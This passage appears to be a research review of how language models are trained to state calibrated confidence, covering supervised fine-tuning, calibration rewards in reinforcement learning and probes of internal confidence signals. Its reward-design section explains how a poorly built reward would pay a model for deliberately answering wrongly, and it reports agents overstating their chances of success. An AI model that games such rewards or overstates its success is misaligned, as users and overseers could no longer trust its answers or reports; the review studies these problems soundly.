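No published test seems to apply supervised confidence training to the leading models of late 2026. Steyvers and colleagues trained models from 2024 and early 2025. *CATWAY* (2026), a study of robot decisions, collected answers in November 2026 from Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, but without training them further. The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 described earlier also relied on prompting.

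In one of those tests, Sánchez gave Claude Fable 5, a current model, a second, harder version of the office questions, with the relevant evidence buried. The model stated at least 90% confidence in 81 answers, down from 97 on the first version. Accuracy among these high-confidence answers fell from 94.8% to 88.9%, but average confidence fell only from 94.5% to 93.5%.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) checked developers' own reports on major models released after GPT-4, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no calibration figures in any of them. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these reports whether the companies already use this kind of training or how well it works.

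### Agents

An agent carries out a task in many steps, and a useful confidence estimate would predict whether the whole attempt will succeed. Without special training, agents are badly overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had coding agents review finished attempts at 100 difficult programming tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted success 73% of the time when the actual rate was 35%, Gemini 3 Pro 77% when it was 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 61% when it was 27%. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average even as they saw more of their own work on programming tasks.

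There seems to be no published test of supervised confidence training on agents either. The nearest experiment is in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen2.5-7B agent in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. At every step, the agent stated its confidence that the attempt would succeed, and the reward depended on how closely that number matched the outcome.

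Four versions of the reward reduced ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this reduction came from the agent learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. In the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, which is better evidence of improvement. The agent became better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but no better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task.

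Hathidara also reports that the same method worked when the agent trained in TextWorld, another text game. Hathidara calls this "transfer", but it doesn't show that confidence learned in one game carries over to the other, let alone from trivia questions to programming.

### Long conversations

There also seems to be no published test of how well a model fine-tuned to state its confidence does in long conversations. Existing studies suggest that the test would be hard. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three open models factual questions and then tried to talk them out of their answers. ECE for stated confidence rose from the first reply to the second in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, it rose from 0.22 to 0.42. Training only on single questions gives a model no examples of how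 its confidence should change when a user objects.

Confidence should also rise as a model receives useful information. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested widely used confidence estimation methods on conversations in which clues gradually accumulate. The methods were poorly calibrated, and their estimates did not reliably rise as clues were added.

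As a remedy, Zhang, Li and colleagues propose a small separate network that reads the model's internal activity and estimates confidence at each turn. It kept ECE on the second reply below 0.10 for all three models, and a version trained on trivia worked nearly as well on two other sets of factual questions. But the network doesn't change the model's text, so a user would see the better estimate only if the developer displayed it next to the reply.

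## Does a trained "90%" report something the model knows about itself?

Trained confidence carries over to some new subjects and tasks but not others, depending on what the training taught the model.

One possibility is readout, in which the network already contains some sign of whether its answer is likely to be correct, and training connects that sign to the number it writes. Another is that the model learns to recognise the kinds of questions it tends to get wrong, such as those with long numbers or about obscure people. An outside observer who had studied the training set could spot these too. A third possibility is that the model learns only the format, meaning which percentages to write and how often.

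### Telling readout, difficulty and format apart

A model could learn some of each, but they predict different results.

| What training teaches | Confidence on new questions | Right and wrong answers to the same question | A second model trained on the same labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout | Follows this model's own successes and failures | Higher for the right answer, if the sign concerns the answer | Predicts this model's errors less well |
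| Difficulty | Lower where questions look hard | The same for both | Does as well |
| Format | Unrelated to correctness, though ECE may fall | The same for both | Does as well |

Training on shuffled labels shows how much of an improvement comes from format alone, because it teaches a model which numbers to write but not which answers they belong to. In Cacioli's experiment, only the real labels improved AUROC. But format explains much of the gain in calibration, since random labels produced about two thirds of the ECE improvement in Jang and colleagues' experiment.

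Readout and difficulty are harder to separate, because difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Both are right on 40, both are wrong on 20, and each is right on a different 20 that the other gets wrong. Someone who knows only how many of the two models get each question right can predict either model's correctness with an AUROC of 0.92. That person does no better than chance on the 40 questions where the models differ, so only those questions can show whether a model has information about its own errors.

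The best control would therefore be to train a second model on the first one's labels and compare their predictions on questions that only one of them answers correctly. The closest existing results suggest that a model has no advantage in predicting its own errors. Mielke and colleagues' BERT predicted BlenderBot's errors about as well as a calibrator that read BlenderBot's internal states, and Kapoor and colleagues' Mistral judged Llama's answers better than Llama did. Lin and colleagues' digit-count regression and embedding probe are weaker controls than a second language model. Steyvers and colleagues found that training on stated confidence didn't improve choices between questions, which is also evidence against a single sign of correctness that a model can use in every task.

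Another control changes the answer in the prompt but keeps the question the same. If confidence falls when a wrong answer replaces a right one, it doesn't depend only on the question's difficulty. That still doesn't prove self-knowledge, because a second model that is accurate on the subject could also assign lower confidence to the wrong answer.

### When the network works out its confidence

Researchers can also look inside the network for a sign that an answer is correct. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced how Google's Gemma 3 27B produces a confidence rating without special training to do so. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own answer, a line break, a request to rate its confidence and a final colon. The model then wrote a confidence category.

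A network processes text from left to right, so its activity at the line break can't depend on the request that follows. If the network holds a confidence signal there, it must have formed that signal while processing the answer, before anyone asked for a rating.

The researchers recorded the network's activity at the line break for high-confidence and low-confidence answers and took the average difference. They then added this difference to the network's activity on other questions, a technique called steering. This raised the stated confidence, and subtracting the difference lowered it. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also worked, but in later layers (30 to 35). Steering at the token just after the line break or just before the answer had no effect.

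They also replaced the activity at the line break with activity recorded on another question. The model's confidence in a high-confidence answer fell if the replacement came from a low-confidence answer, but hardly changed if it came from another high-confidence one. The question and answer stayed the same, so the information about confidence must have come from the replacement activity.

Finally, they stopped the colon from drawing on particular earlier tokens. With a shortened prompt, blocking the colon's access to the line break changed the rating in about 21% of replies. Blocking its access to the question and answer changed the rating in about 10%, no more than blocking its access to an irrelevant token. The network therefore seems to form its confidence as it finishes the answer and retrieve it when asked. Most of these results held on mathematics and exam questions and in two other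 models, including one that reasons at length before answering.

A confidence signal therefore exists before any training to state it, as readout requires. It is less clear how well this signal predicts correctness. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activity at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the network evaluates how well the answer fits the question. But the extra information in that activity predicts the model's stated confidence, which may not match whether the answer is right. The answer's average token probability predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) points out that an answer's token probability changes with the text before it, so the 10% may also depend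 on the prompt.

A companion study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), compares how confidence and question difficulty affect abstention. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability of the option it chose, then repeated the questions with an extra option to abstain. They measured each question's difficulty by GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 runs with the options in different orders. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect on abstention as difficulty did, and measures of the question's topic and wording added little. In Gemma, whose network the researchers could steer, abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence.

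However, GPT-4o used the signal poorly. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer every question. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, so dropping the same number of its least confident answers would probably have raised accuracy much further.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar offer an explanation for why a model can contain useful information about its accuracy and still state its confidence inaccurately. They sampled 50 answers to each question from open models with seven or eight billion parameters, then fitted a linear probe to predict each question's success rate from the network's activity at the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the predictions correlated at 0.80 with the true success rates.

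A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state if asked to rate a problem without solving it. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of possible internal activity. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so a change in activity along the accuracy direction would barely affect the second probe's prediction of stated confidence.

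Miao and Ungar measured how the model's average activity differed between high and low stated confidence, and compared this with how it differed between high and low accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the similarity between the two differences reached +0.26. When it also had to solve the problem in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, which means that the activity behind high confidence partly resembled the activity behind low accuracy.

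The remedy uses the accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each question. A curve fitted to other questions gives the steering strength that should make the model state that target on average. The program steers the model only while it writes its confidence, in a separate run from the solution. On competition mathematics, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. These figures compare the average of 50 stated confidences with the success rate over 50 solutions, so they measure question-level confidence and give little information about any single reply.

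The experiment is good evidence that the network contains enough information for calibrated confidence before any confidence training. It is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the probe reads the network before the model answers and may only detect hard problems. The probe also supplies the target, so fine-tuning might not create the same link by itself. Kumaran and colleagues' probes could read correctness even at positions where steering had no effect, so a probe can find information that plays no part in what the model writes.

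### Confidence that ignores correctness

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched for the parts of a network that raise its stated confidence. They had two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, answer factual questions and rate each answer from 0 to 99. They then replaced each wrong answer with the correct one and measured how much the model's preference for high ratings over low ones changed. For the cases where this preference fell sharply, they traced the components responsible.

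Most of the components that mattered were in the middle and late layers, and they were largely the same across question sets. In Qwen2.5-3B, eight of the ten strongest components on one set were also among the ten strongest on each of the other two.

A control experiment helps explain what these components respond to. Qwen wrongly answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. The researchers replaced answers like this with the truth ("politician"), a synonym of the truth ("political leader"), another wrong occupation ("priest") or an unrelated phrase ("board game"). On their scale, the preference for high ratings fell by an average of 8.5 for the truth, 8.2 for the synonym, 7.7 for the other wrong occupation and 8.7 for the unrelated phrase. The model gave its own wrong answer high confidence and gave any replacement much less, whether true or false.

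These components therefore respond to whether the model chose the answer, and hardly at all to whether the answer is correct. But the researchers had selected cases in which the correct answer lowered confidence. In cases where the correct answer raised confidence, the ten strongest components were entirely different, so the network may have another route through which correctness does affect confidence.

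Weakening the components improves calibration, but better calibration alone doesn't make confidence more informative. On PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects, steering Llama 3.2 3B's ten strongest components reduced ECE from 0.570 to 0.063, with a Brier score of 0.146. Replacing their output with a fixed average reduced ECE further, to 0.018, but gave a worse Brier score of 0.161. This suggests that the replacement also removed some of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would show whether it did. A simple correction formula fitted to graded answers reached an ECE of 0.008 on half of the questions without changing the network.

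Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, found a related weakness by changing the answers in the prompt. They sampled up to 30 answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B and recorded the probability each model gave to every confidence level after each answer. For many pairs of answers to the same question, these probabilities were nearly identical. Some pairs may have been two wordings of one answer, which would make the effect of changing the answer look smaller than it is. Even so, we would expect this result if the models' confidence before confidence training depended mostly on the question.

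They started with 4,000 TriviaQA questions, kept those the model answered correctly under greedy decoding, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. The loss favours a wide gap between the two confidences and pushes their sum toward 100%. Since every question appears with both a right and a wrong answer, the question alone gives no clue to which is right, and the model can reduce the loss only by using the answer. The table shows AUROC before and after training. The MMLU exam questions and LogiQA logic puzzles were not in the training data.

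| Model | TriviaQA | MMLU | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.562 → 0.770 | 0.508 → 0.692 | 0.505 → 0.579 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.516 → 0.747 | 0.515 → 0.627 | 0.521 → 0.593 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.527 → 0.774 | 0.501 → 0.659 | 0.509 → 0.578 |

Seo and colleagues repeated their internal analysis on the trained models and attributed the gains to confidence that depends more on the answer. But pairing the answers doesn't seem essential. ConfTuner, which trains on one answer per question, had a higher AUROC than ADVICE on all three sets for Mistral and Gemma, but a lower AUROC on all three for Llama.

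A model could also satisfy the ADVICE loss without tracking which answers are correct. The right answer in each pair is always the one the model gives under greedy decoding, so the model only needs to state high confidence in its own first choice. Its stated confidence would then reflect something inside the network, but that would be its preference for an answer, which differs from correctness on every question the model consistently gets wrong.

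### Inside models trained to state confidence

Most of the internal evidence comes from models without confidence training. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, examined a Llama model before and after such training, but they used reinforcement learning.

| Study | Models examined | Confidence training |
|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues (both studies) | Gemma 3 27B and others | None |
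| Miao and Ungar | Three models of 7–8B | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Llama 3.2 3B | None |
| Seo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B | Before and after fine-tuning on paired answers |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Before and after reinforcement learning |
| Jang and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Supervised fine-tuning on success rates, behaviour only |

None of these studies looks inside a model after ordinary supervised fine-tuning on success rates, the method behind "I'm about 90% confident".

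Guo and colleagues rewarded the model according to the Brier score of its stated confidence. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. They also compared the network's activity before and after training, at the token where it writes its confidence. Their similarity measure equals 1 when two networks arrange a set of examples in the same way, and it stayed close to 1 in every layer. The model's next-token probabilities changed mainly at the confidence digits and much less during the reasoning.

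The researchers translated the activity in each layer into a confidence number. Before training, both right and wrong answers ended up with high numbers. After training, the visible change was in the late layers, which moved many of the wrong answers to low numbers. The paper also describes a much larger change to the late layers, but that came from separate training to write an "uncertain" marker during reasoning.

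Guo and colleagues conclude that confidence training sharpens a structure the network already had. The correlation between stated confidence and success rate rose from 0.18 to 0.52, so learning the format can't be the whole explanation. But the result doesn't show whether the stated confidence reflects the model's knowledge of itself or only the difficulty of the question. A network could represent how hard a question is before any confidence training, and connecting that representation to the confidence digits would change the other layers just as little.

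The self-checking that Jang and colleagues observed raises the same problem. Training on random labels hardly lengthened the solutions, so training on the real labels changed more than the format of the answers. But a model that had learned to recognise hard-looking problems might also check its work more often on them.

Jang and colleagues argue that the model draws on internal uncertainty, because its confidence was about equally well calibrated before and after it reasoned. The result would be explained at least as well if the model were estimating how difficult the question is. Before it reasons, the model has only the question to judge from. If its confidence is no better calibrated after a full solution, that confidence probably reflects the question more than the solution.

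Another of their experiments suggests that low confidence stated in advance can be partly self-fulfilling. When the model stated low confidence before solving a problem, the researchers told it to try a different approach. On the 143 problems where it had stated 10%, accuracy rose by 55 percentage points, so it must have solved more than half of them on the second attempt. These problems were therefore not very hard for it, and writing a low number first may have made the first attempt worse. Models trained to state confidence first were also less accurate in the paper's other tests.

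### Calibration and honesty

Lin and colleagues call a model honest if it can communicate in words what it represents internally, and they add that a calibrated model need not be honest in this sense. Suppose a model writes "90%" whenever a question looks easy, and nine in ten of those answers are right. Its confidence is calibrated, even if activity elsewhere in the network indicates that a particular answer is doubtful but doesn't affect the number.

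*Alignment for Honesty* trains a model to say "I'm about 90% confident to answer the question correctly", which is worded as a statement about the model itself. A program wrote that sentence from a count of correct samples, without examining what the network represented. So whether the trained model's "90%" is honest depends on which internal information, if any, the training has connected to it.

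A model can also be honest but badly calibrated. If it names Sydney as Australia's capital in all ten samples, and nothing in the network favours another answer, "I'm certain it's Sydney" is honest, though wrong. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) call confidence faithful when the decisiveness of an answer's wording matches how consistently the model gives that answer. Eikema and colleagues trained models toward this goal, choosing phrases according to how well the samples agreed. A rule of that kind gives the Sydney reply the highest possible confidence, while the success-rate rule gives it 0% or a refusal.

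The choice matters most when the model gives the same answer every time it is asked a question. Suppose this happens on 100 questions, and the model is right on 70 and wrong on 30, including the one about Australia's capital. The mapped score, which converts agreement into the share of answers with that level of agreement that are correct, would label all 100 with 70%.

| Label | Confidence for "Sydney" | Brier score if the model reproduces every label |
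|---|---|---|
| Consistency score | 100% | 0.30 |
| Mapped score | 70% | 0.21 |
| Success rate | 0% | 0 |

On new questions, the model can reach the last score only if something inside the network separates the 30 wrong answers from the 70 right ones. If such a signal exists, success-rate labels can make the model more accurate and more honest, because they bring out information that its unanimous samples don't show. If there is none, the model has no way to pick out the answers that should get 0%. Ordinary fine-tuning with greedy decoding would then produce the most common label, 100%, the same as the consistency score. A squared-error loss would produce 70%, the same as the mapped score.

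The evidence for such a sign is weak for mistakes like "Sydney". In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, refusal training worked much less well on errors that came from real associations. Where no sign exists, the mapped score is the best label for someone deciding whether to rely on an answer. It ranks answers by the model's consistency but replaces the misleading 100% with the share of such answers that are right. A researcher studying what the model treats as true would do better with the consistency score, because a low number based on the answer key would hide how consistently the model answers "Sydney".

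## Is supervised fine-tuning enough, or is reinforcement learning needed too?

In supervised fine-tuning, a program sets in advance the confidence each training reply should state. In reinforcement learning, the model answers a question and states a confidence of its own, the program scores the reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. No example contains a label such as "90%", so the model learns which numbers score well by trying them.

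### A reward for stating the true probability

Let $c$ be the stated confidence and $z$ the outcome, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

The first term rewards a correct answer, and the second subtracts the squared error of the confidence, as in the Brier score. Suppose that answers which look like this one to the model are right with probability $p$. The average reward is then

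$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = p^2 - (c - p)^2$$

The stated confidence affects only the last term, which is zero when $c = p$, so the average reward is highest when the model states the true probability. That reward is then $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36 if the model states 60%, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. An answer with a 30% chance can't average more than 0.09.

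Without the first term, the model would score better by deliberately answering wrongly. It would lose 0.24 on average by giving the first answer with an honest confidence of 60%, and nothing by giving an answer it knows is wrong with a confidence of 0%. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove that the combined reward removes this incentive. They also show that a logarithmic penalty can't simply replace the squared one, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. With it, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average even if the model honestly stated 50%, while a deliberately wrong answer stated at 0% would earn 0.

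ConfTuner's loss averages the squared error over every confidence value the model might write, so it favours the same number as a squared-error reward would, without reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model keeps learning from new replies, and the reward can also change how it reasons and what it answers.

### Tests on unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of its uncertainty and then states its confidence as a number. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that came with paragraphs to read. For each question, a program had removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs that held the answer. They then tested the model on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and everyday knowledge.

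| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six new sets | ECE, six new sets | AUROC, six new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier for confidence | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

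Rewarding only correct answers made calibration worse on the new sets, while RLCR halved the untrained model's ECE and raised AUROC by 0.14. Most of the gain came from the reward rather than from the model's written analysis of its uncertainty. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, ECE on the new sets rose only from 0.21 to 0.26. Adding the analysis to the model trained only for correct answers lowered its ECE from 0.46 to 0.39.

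The classifier in the third row is a second copy of the model, trained on right-or-wrong labels. It came close to RLCR on calibration but was worse at ranking answers on the new sets. This is evidence for reinforcement learning over one kind of supervised training, but the classifier never writes a confidence statement and judges another model's answers.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, use the logarithmic penalty safely by fixing the answer first. The model answers, and then the program treats that answer as part of the prompt and rewards only the confidence. The reward is $\log c$ if the answer is right and $\log(1-c)$ if it is wrong. On average this is

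$$p\log c + (1-p)\log(1-c)$$

which is also highest at $c = p$. The model states a whole number from 0 to 10, and the program limits the penalty at both ends, where the logarithm would be infinite.

They trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA and tested it on CommonsenseQA and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. For comparison, they trained a supervised probe, a small classifier that takes the network's internal activations as input. Each cell in the table gives ECE, then AUROC.

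| Test set | Untrained | Supervised probe | Rewarding Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.346 / 0.586 | 0.019 / 0.817 | 0.023 / 0.859 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 / 0.543 | 0.482 / 0.537 | 0.293 / 0.639 |
| MedQA | 0.448 / 0.508 | 0.210 / 0.551 | 0.115 / 0.665 |

The trained model ranked answers better on both new sets. Its calibration improved greatly on MedQA but not on CommonsenseQA. The probe did about as well as the trained model on trivia but much worse elsewhere. This is weak evidence about fine-tuning the whole model, since Kapoor and colleagues had also found that a small classifier on an unchanged network transferred poorly.

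Neither team compared its method with supervised fine-tuning on rule-written confidence statements. Damani and colleagues did try a short round of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR, using 500 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 had written the analyses of uncertainty. After training on mathematics, this version gave better confidence scores on five unfamiliar datasets than RLCR alone, with an ECE of 0.18 rather than 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.66 rather than 0.60. But its accuracy on them was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone and 47.8% for the untrained model. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it knew.

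### Why low confidence stays rare

Reinforcement learning can reward a model only for the confidence numbers it writes, and most models rarely write low ones. Wang and colleagues argue that this limits all such methods, and they designed CalibSFT, a round of supervised fine-tuning, to correct it before reinforcement learning begins.

Their argument rests on how strongly training pushes each confidence value up or down. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model writes value $i$, $u_i$ the average reward for writing it, and $J$ the average reward over all values. The network gives each value a raw score $\eta_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities. The push on a score is

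$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose that, for answers that are right 30% of the time, the model states 95% confidence in 99 of 100 replies and 30% in the other. Counting only the confidence part of the reward, stating 30% earns −0.21 on average and stating 95% earns −0.63. The push toward 30% is therefore about 0.01 × 0.42, or 0.004. If the model stated the two numbers equally often, the push would be 0.106, about 25 times as strong. In practice, the program samples only a few replies at a time, and a group of eight has a 92% chance of including none that state 30%.

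Ordinary supervised fine-tuning does not have this problem. When the label is 30%, the gradient that raises that value's logit is $1 - \pi_i$, here 0.99, so it is strongest for numbers the model almost never writes.

Wang and colleagues saw the predicted crowding of confidence values when they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. The model's accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath, a set of hard science and mathematics problems, than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower. On general questions, 66% of its replies gave one of its three most common confidence values.

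The formula describes a slow start, though, which enough training can overcome. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' Llama also began with nearly all its confidence at 8 or above and learned to use lower numbers without any preparation. It had only eleven values to choose from, and it trained for seven days on one processor. The RLCR model that Wang and colleagues trained for 160 steps also learned some discrimination, with its AUROC on mathematics rising from 0.719 to 0.824.

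### How CalibSFT prepares the model

The program samples 50 replies to each of about 37,000 mathematics problems and grades them. It then replaces the confidence in each reply with a label that is half the question's success rate $q$ and half the outcome of that reply:

$$c^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}z$$

If the model solves a problem 80% of the time, its right answers are labeled 90% and its wrong ones 40%. The average label is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, the same as the success rate. Wang and colleagues prove that mixing the outcome into the label therefore leaves 80% as the best single confidence for that question under the Brier score and similar measures.

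The proof doesn't quite describe the training, which uses ordinary cross-entropy on the digits. If the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it learns from cross-entropy to write "90%" four times in five and "40%" the rest of the time. Reinforcement learning can correct this, because its reward is highest for "80%".

Equal weights also give every right answer a higher label than every wrong one. With three quarters of the weight on the success rate, a wrong answer to an easy question could get a label of 68% while a right answer to a hard one got 33%. In a smaller experiment on the mathematics tests, equal weights gave an AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.733 for success rates alone and 0.681 for outcomes alone.

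Most labels would otherwise be 0% or 100%, so the program draws the same number of replies for each of the 100 possible labels. This gives reinforcement learning a range of numbers to reward. After supervised training on the unbalanced replies, the model's stated confidence was as varied as if it used about three values equally often, compared with 30 after training on the balanced replies. Wang and colleagues compared the two sets only after supervised training, so we don't know how much of the later gain depends on balancing.

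Under this scheme, labels below 50% always belong to wrong answers and labels above 50% to right ones, so exactly half of the balanced set consists of wrong answers. The model learns only the confidence from those replies, not the faulty solutions, so the loss has two parts of equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reasoning and answer}}^{\text{correct replies}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{confidence}}^{\text{all replies}}$$

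Each part is an average over its own tokens, so the thousands of tokens in a solution don't outweigh the few that state the confidence.

| Training loss, mathematics tests | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 |
| Reasoning in wrong replies included | 58.5% | 0.169 | 0.767 |
| The same, without separate averages | 58.5% | 0.277 | 0.617 |
| Confidence tokens only | 43.6% | 0.174 | 0.746 |

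Including the faulty reasoning made the confidence worse but, surprisingly, left accuracy unchanged. Training only the confidence can lower accuracy, which fell from 59.3% before training to 43.6% in the last row. Jang and colleagues saw accuracy rise when they trained only the confidence in smaller models.

### Results on general questions

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight mathematics datasets and eight general ones. Four of the general datasets test factual recall, and the other four cover reading comprehension, logic puzzles and questions that combine several facts.

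| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | Accuracy, general | ECE, general | Brier score, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.452 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.292 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.311 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.232 | 0.713 |

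On mathematics, supervised fine-tuning alone was about as well calibrated as RLCR alone. On general questions it was better calibrated, but its AUROC fell below that of the untrained model. AUROC fell on seven of the eight sets and rose only on the logic puzzles, which most resemble mathematics. It fell most where the model had to recall facts, dropping from 0.758 to 0.641 on TriviaQA. RLCR trained on the same mathematics problems raised AUROC on TriviaQA to 0.817.

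CalibSFT probably lowered ECE on general questions largely by making the model less confident overall. The untrained model got fewer than a quarter of the questions right on three of the eight sets, so almost any reduction in confidence would have helped there. But on DROP, a reading test where the untrained model got 80% right, the Brier score worsened from 0.182 to 0.333.

The combination did best on every measure of confidence in the table. Combining the two also helped when Wang and colleagues replaced RLCR with any of four other methods, and a repeat of the RLCR comparison with three random seeds gave similar results. But the combined version got more training, and the researchers don't report a longer run of reinforcement learning alone.

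The results also depend on the method. Without CalibSFT, Rewarding Doubt had an ECE of 0.240 and an AUROC of 0.699 on general questions when applied to a model already trained for correct answers. Both scores are better than those of CalibSFT alone. C3RL had an ECE of 0.480 and an AUROC of 0.622, slightly worse than no training.

The difference affects how many questions a model can safely answer. Wang and colleagues set a confidence threshold for each model so that, with 95% assurance, at most 20% of the answers above it would be wrong. On the general sets, none of the five methods alone could meet this limit without refusing every question. After CalibSFT, the models could answer 17% to 23% of the questions. A perfect confidence ranking would allow about 55%.

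### Does supervised training generalise worse?

Wang and colleagues attribute the fall in AUROC to the limited generalisation of supervised training, but another experiment in the same paper casts doubt on this as a general rule. It used the same model, kind of label and eight general sets, but only 5,400 training replies, and training raised AUROC from 0.657 to 0.678.

The smaller set contained one right and one wrong answer to each question, and it left out questions that the model had always or never solved in ten attempts. Training also ran for 80 steps instead of 180. Any of these differences could explain the better result. The label mattered as well, since the same small set gave an AUROC of 0.572 with success rates alone and 0.592 with outcomes alone. These scores are nine to eleven points below the better result, a gap about as large as the gain from adding RLCR to CalibSFT.

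Supervised fine-tuning also transfers well to new questions that resemble the training ones. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-14B on 10,000 replies to TriviaQA questions and tested it on three other sets of factual questions.

The confidence labels come from a linear probe, which the researchers trained to predict whether an answer is right from the model's internal activity just before it writes the answer. A program then replaced every confidence figure in the sampled replies with the probe's score. A second language model kept only replies whose wording matched the new number, so that "definitely true" didn't appear next to 35%. After fine-tuning, the model states its confidence without the probe.

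| Training of Qwen3-14B | ECE, new factual sets | AUROC, new factual sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Success rates as labels | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Probe scores as labels | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Average probe score for the question | 0.099 | 0.785 |
| ConfTuner's loss | 0.125 | 0.815 |

Every supervised method, including training on plain success rates, improved both measures. ConfTuner, which scores confidence by its squared error, had the best AUROC. This suggests that some of the advantage of reinforcement learning may come from that scoring, which supervised training can also use. But ConfTuner trained only the final number. When its replies also mentioned a confidence during the reasoning, the two figures differed by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the model trained on probe scores.

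The success rates were closer to the model's true accuracy on the training questions than the probe scores were, but they made worse labels. To find out why, Xi and colleagues combined the order of one set with the values of the other. Success rates adjusted to the probe's range of values still gave an ECE of 0.233 on the new sets, compared with 0.145 for the probe's order with the success rates' values. Their explanation is that the probe ranks questions by something the network already represents, which the model can learn to report, while success rates also vary for reasons the network doesn't represent. The model can only memorise that part of the variation question by question.

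As one would expect, the labels are too high for mistakes the model makes consistently, like "Sydney". In a multiple-choice test, when the model chose the same wrong option regardless of the order of the options, the probe gave that option an average confidence of 67%. Xi and colleagues also did not run reinforcement learning for comparison, and they tested transfer from one set of factual questions to another, which is easier than transfer from mathematics to facts.

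### Other direct comparisons

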